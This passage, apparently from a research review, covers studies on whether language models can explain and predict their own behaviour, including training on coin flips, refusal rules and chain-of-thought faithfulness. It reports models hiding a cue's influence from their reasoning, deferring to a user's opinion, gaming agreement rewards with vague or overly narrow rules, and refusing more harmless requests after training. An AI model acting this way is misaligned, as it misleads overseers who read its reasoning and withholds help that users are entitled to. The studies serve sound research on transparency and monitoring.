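| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but outsiders' explanations produced about 90% of the gain. Even for GPT-5, the advantage is only about one more correct prediction per hundred.

One case shows why a model's own explanation helps predict its other answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the short time in the job, while Sonnet's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time in the job. All five predictors got the model's answer right after reading its own explanation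 and wrong after reading the other model's.

The models could consult their written reasoning, which the outsiders did not see. This may explain some of their advantage but not all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce separate reasoning and still had an advantage, though the smallest. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning in two other models, using each one's explanations as the outside explanations for the other. Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage of 3.4 points with no reasoning and 4.9 to 6.5 points with it, so the reasoning may have helped. GPT-5.2 had its largest advantage, 8.9 points, with no reasoning, but that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 4.5 to 13.2).

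Even with reasoning turned off, a model sometimes wrote a chain of thought before answering, because the researchers randomly varied whether its explanation came before or after its answer. When the explanation comes first, the answer can depend on it. Comparing the two orders would show whether the advantage persists when the model writes nothing before it answers.

The researchers interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge, but it may only show that a model applies much the same assumptions about employees each time. Even with no access to how it reached this particular answer, Sonnet could state its general assumption that low pay makes people leave, and that statement would still predict its other answers better than GPT-5.2's assumptions do. Comparing near-identical models would be a stricter test, as with word probabilities.

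### Training explanations and behaviour to match

If an explanation and a model's behaviour disagree, training can change either one. Li recommends changing both, and expects that fitting behaviour to explanations would push models towards behaviour that people can describe and predict. Li also notes that training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so that explanations that were correct before training no longer are.

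Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tested both directions on Llama 3.1 8B, with the kind of reward for agreement that *Position* had proposed. Their first experiment used coins. Llama learned to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For half of them the training data also stated the probability, and for the other half it contained only sequences of flips. The researchers then took 40 coins from the second half and rewarded Llama for stating a probability p that fitted a sequence of its own flips, with h heads and t tails:

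reward = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

If Llama produces 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The researchers tested Llama on the remaining ten coins, comparing its stated probabilities with its own flips by R², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average for every coin. On these ten coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had directly learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

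The second experiment concerned refusals. Llama described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests that involve personal information, and separately responded to a request from that category. Eight copies of the model then judged whether the response followed the stated rule. Each judge had a different moral outlook, such as utilitarianism or its rejection, so that a rule open to many readings would divide them. Their average verdict was the reward. A parameter λ determined what the training changed:

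loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes only the explanations at λ = 0, only the behaviour at λ = 1, and both at λ = 0.5. It used 756 requests from eight categories. The judges' scores also rose on 84 new requests from those categories and on requests from two categories left out of training.

In a test that didn't rely on these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 400 borderline requests and predicted, with and without access to Llama's rule, which ones Llama would refuse. The accuracies with the rule in this table follow from the other two columns.

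| What the training changed | Accuracy without the rule | NSG | Accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | −0.09 | about 71% |
| Explanations | 73.2% | 0.81 | about 95% |
| Behaviour | 78.5% | −0.29 | about 72% |

Changing both gave an NSG of 0.66. In another test, Gemini read the rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse under that rule. Llama refused 36% before training and 92% after training on explanations. Changing the behaviour did more for safety. Attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 15% of the time before training and 0.5% after.

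Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They ran two-option questions with and without an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. A simulator read the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicted the model's answer without the cue. Training rewarded reasoning that led to a correct prediction and penalised reasoning that misled the simulator. When the reasoning failed, an untrained copy of the model made up to ten attempts to rewrite it to state the cue's influence, and the model trained on the version that worked.

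The simulator's score is the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers it detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified as uninfluenced. A simulator that never predicts that a cue influenced an answer scores zero, even if most answers are uninfluenced. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points for gpt-oss-120b on four sets of questions. On a set about logical entailment, detection rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to types of cue absent from training.

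The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, when a language model wrote the related questions, for instance by changing "most" to "least".

### Behaviour that is easier to predict

Agreement can improve because a model's behaviour becomes simpler. For example, a model that refuses every request and says so is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues added a reward that discouraged needless refusals to prevent this, but Llama's refusals of harmless everyday requests still rose from 1% to 10% when they trained its behaviour.

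A predictor that never sees the explanation can detect such simplification, and both studies used one. In the table above, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points after behaviour training and hardly changed after explanation training. Behaviour training evidently made Llama easier to predict without seeing its rules, but seeing them still lowered Gemini's accuracy. Llama became even more predictable, at 81.5%, when training rewarded good behaviour without reference to any stated rule. Li's expectation therefore holds in part, since behaviour did become more predictable, but this didn't require fitting it to explanations.

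Hase and Potts used a simulator that was given the model's answer but not its reasoning. With cues, its predictions hardly improved, so those gains came from the reasoning. With the generated questions, its predictions improved on two of the four datasets, where the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the benefit of having the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points.

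### Rules too vague or too narrow to be wrong

A model's stated rule can also agree with its other answers because the rule is vague. In early versions of the refusal experiment, Llama often gave the rule "be safe" for every category, and nearly any response could count as following it. The researchers then asked for specific criteria and used several judges instead of one.

These measures discouraged vague rules but allowed narrow ones. One request was for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Before training, Llama wrote the policy, and the judges found that this broke its rule about requests concerning AI and human control. After explanation training, it still wrote the policy, but its rule for that category now prohibited only instructions for hacking credit cards, suicide methods and physical harm. All eight judges accepted this,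 although their instructions were to reject a rule irrelevant to the request.

The rise from 36% to 92% may partly reflect test requests that were easier to predict, because Gemini wrote new ones for each rule. Under a trained rule about catastrophic risks, it asked how to engineer a highly lethal virus. A rule that mentions only extreme harms leads to extreme test requests, which almost any assistant would refuse. The test on 400 borderline requests avoids this problem because the requests were fixed in advance. However, a rule that excludes only extreme harms still leads the predictor to predict an answer nearly every time, which is accurate if Llama does answer nearly every time. Comparing the rules with a predictor that always guesses "it will answer" would show how much more information they contain.

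A narrow rule can still be accurate, perhaps more so than Llama's original rules. But training can make a rule more precise only if the data includes both cases that fit the rule and cases that don't. When Pres and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which complies with most requests, agreement rose but the rules became only slightly more useful for predicting refusals.

In the coin experiment, Llama had to state a number, and its reward fell if the number was too cautious or too extreme. A penalty also kept its flips close to those it had produced before, so it couldn't change its behaviour to match a convenient statement.

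### Whether the models learned about themselves

The coin results are also the best evidence in these studies for better self-knowledge. The probabilities were arbitrary, so Llama couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge of coins or language models, and the training for agreement didn't include the ten test coins. Llama could already produce the flips, so it had the information in some form, and the training taught it to state that information as a number. This doesn't establish privileged access, because anyone could estimate the same probabilities by counting Llama's flips.

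The evidence is weaker for refusals, because a rule that predicts Llama's refusals might predict those of most assistants equally well. Using one model's rules to predict another model's refusals would test this, much as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* exchanged explanations between models, but the refusal experiment compared only versions of the same Llama model.

The training with cues raises a different problem, because the model writes its reasoning before it answers. In one case, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think she wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b sided with her. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion but didn't say it had influenced the answer. After training, the model wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and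 that its answer was therefore "No".

The simulator can now read directly from the text what the model would answer without the cue. Poché and colleagues warn that such tests can reward leaks. When they hid the names of the classes, an "explanation" that merely revealed them beat every real method they tried. In the doughnut case, the leaked information is at least a fact about the model's behaviour. But the model may now defer openly instead of being swayed silently, in which case the sentence about adjusting is part of how it reaches "No", not a report of a hidden influence. An experimenter could test this by deleting that sentence and letting the model continue. If the answer changed to "Yes", the sentence was helping to produce the "No". For someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, either outcome is better than an influence that doesn't appear in the reasoning.

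Other results suggest that the model learned a fairly specific habit. Training on cues didn't help with the generated questions, and training on the generated questions didn't help with cues. Training on cues also hardly helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. With Qwen3 235B, the score on those rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score on cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%. In a further experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the second version of the question, so the model had to say in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect it, and could only guess which cue to discuss. This may also explain the small gains on generated questions, since a model can't predict which of its many dispositions the next question will test.

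*Would this change your answer?* tried to train models to give broader explanations, using outside investigations of thousands of surprising behaviours. Qwen3.5 397B became better at recognising when a planted cue had determined its answer (from 59% to 68%), but Qwen3 8B did not improve. Training made the explanations sound more like the results of an investigation, but they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. When other models used the explanations to predict behaviour in new cases, weak predictors benefited, while strong ones did worse because of these claims.

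None of the studies that trained models for agreement compared a model's explanations with those of a second model that had learned from the same record of the first model's behaviour. One could show Llama and a second model the same thousand requests with Llama's responses, have each write rules for when Llama refuses, and test which rules better predict Llama's responses to new requests.
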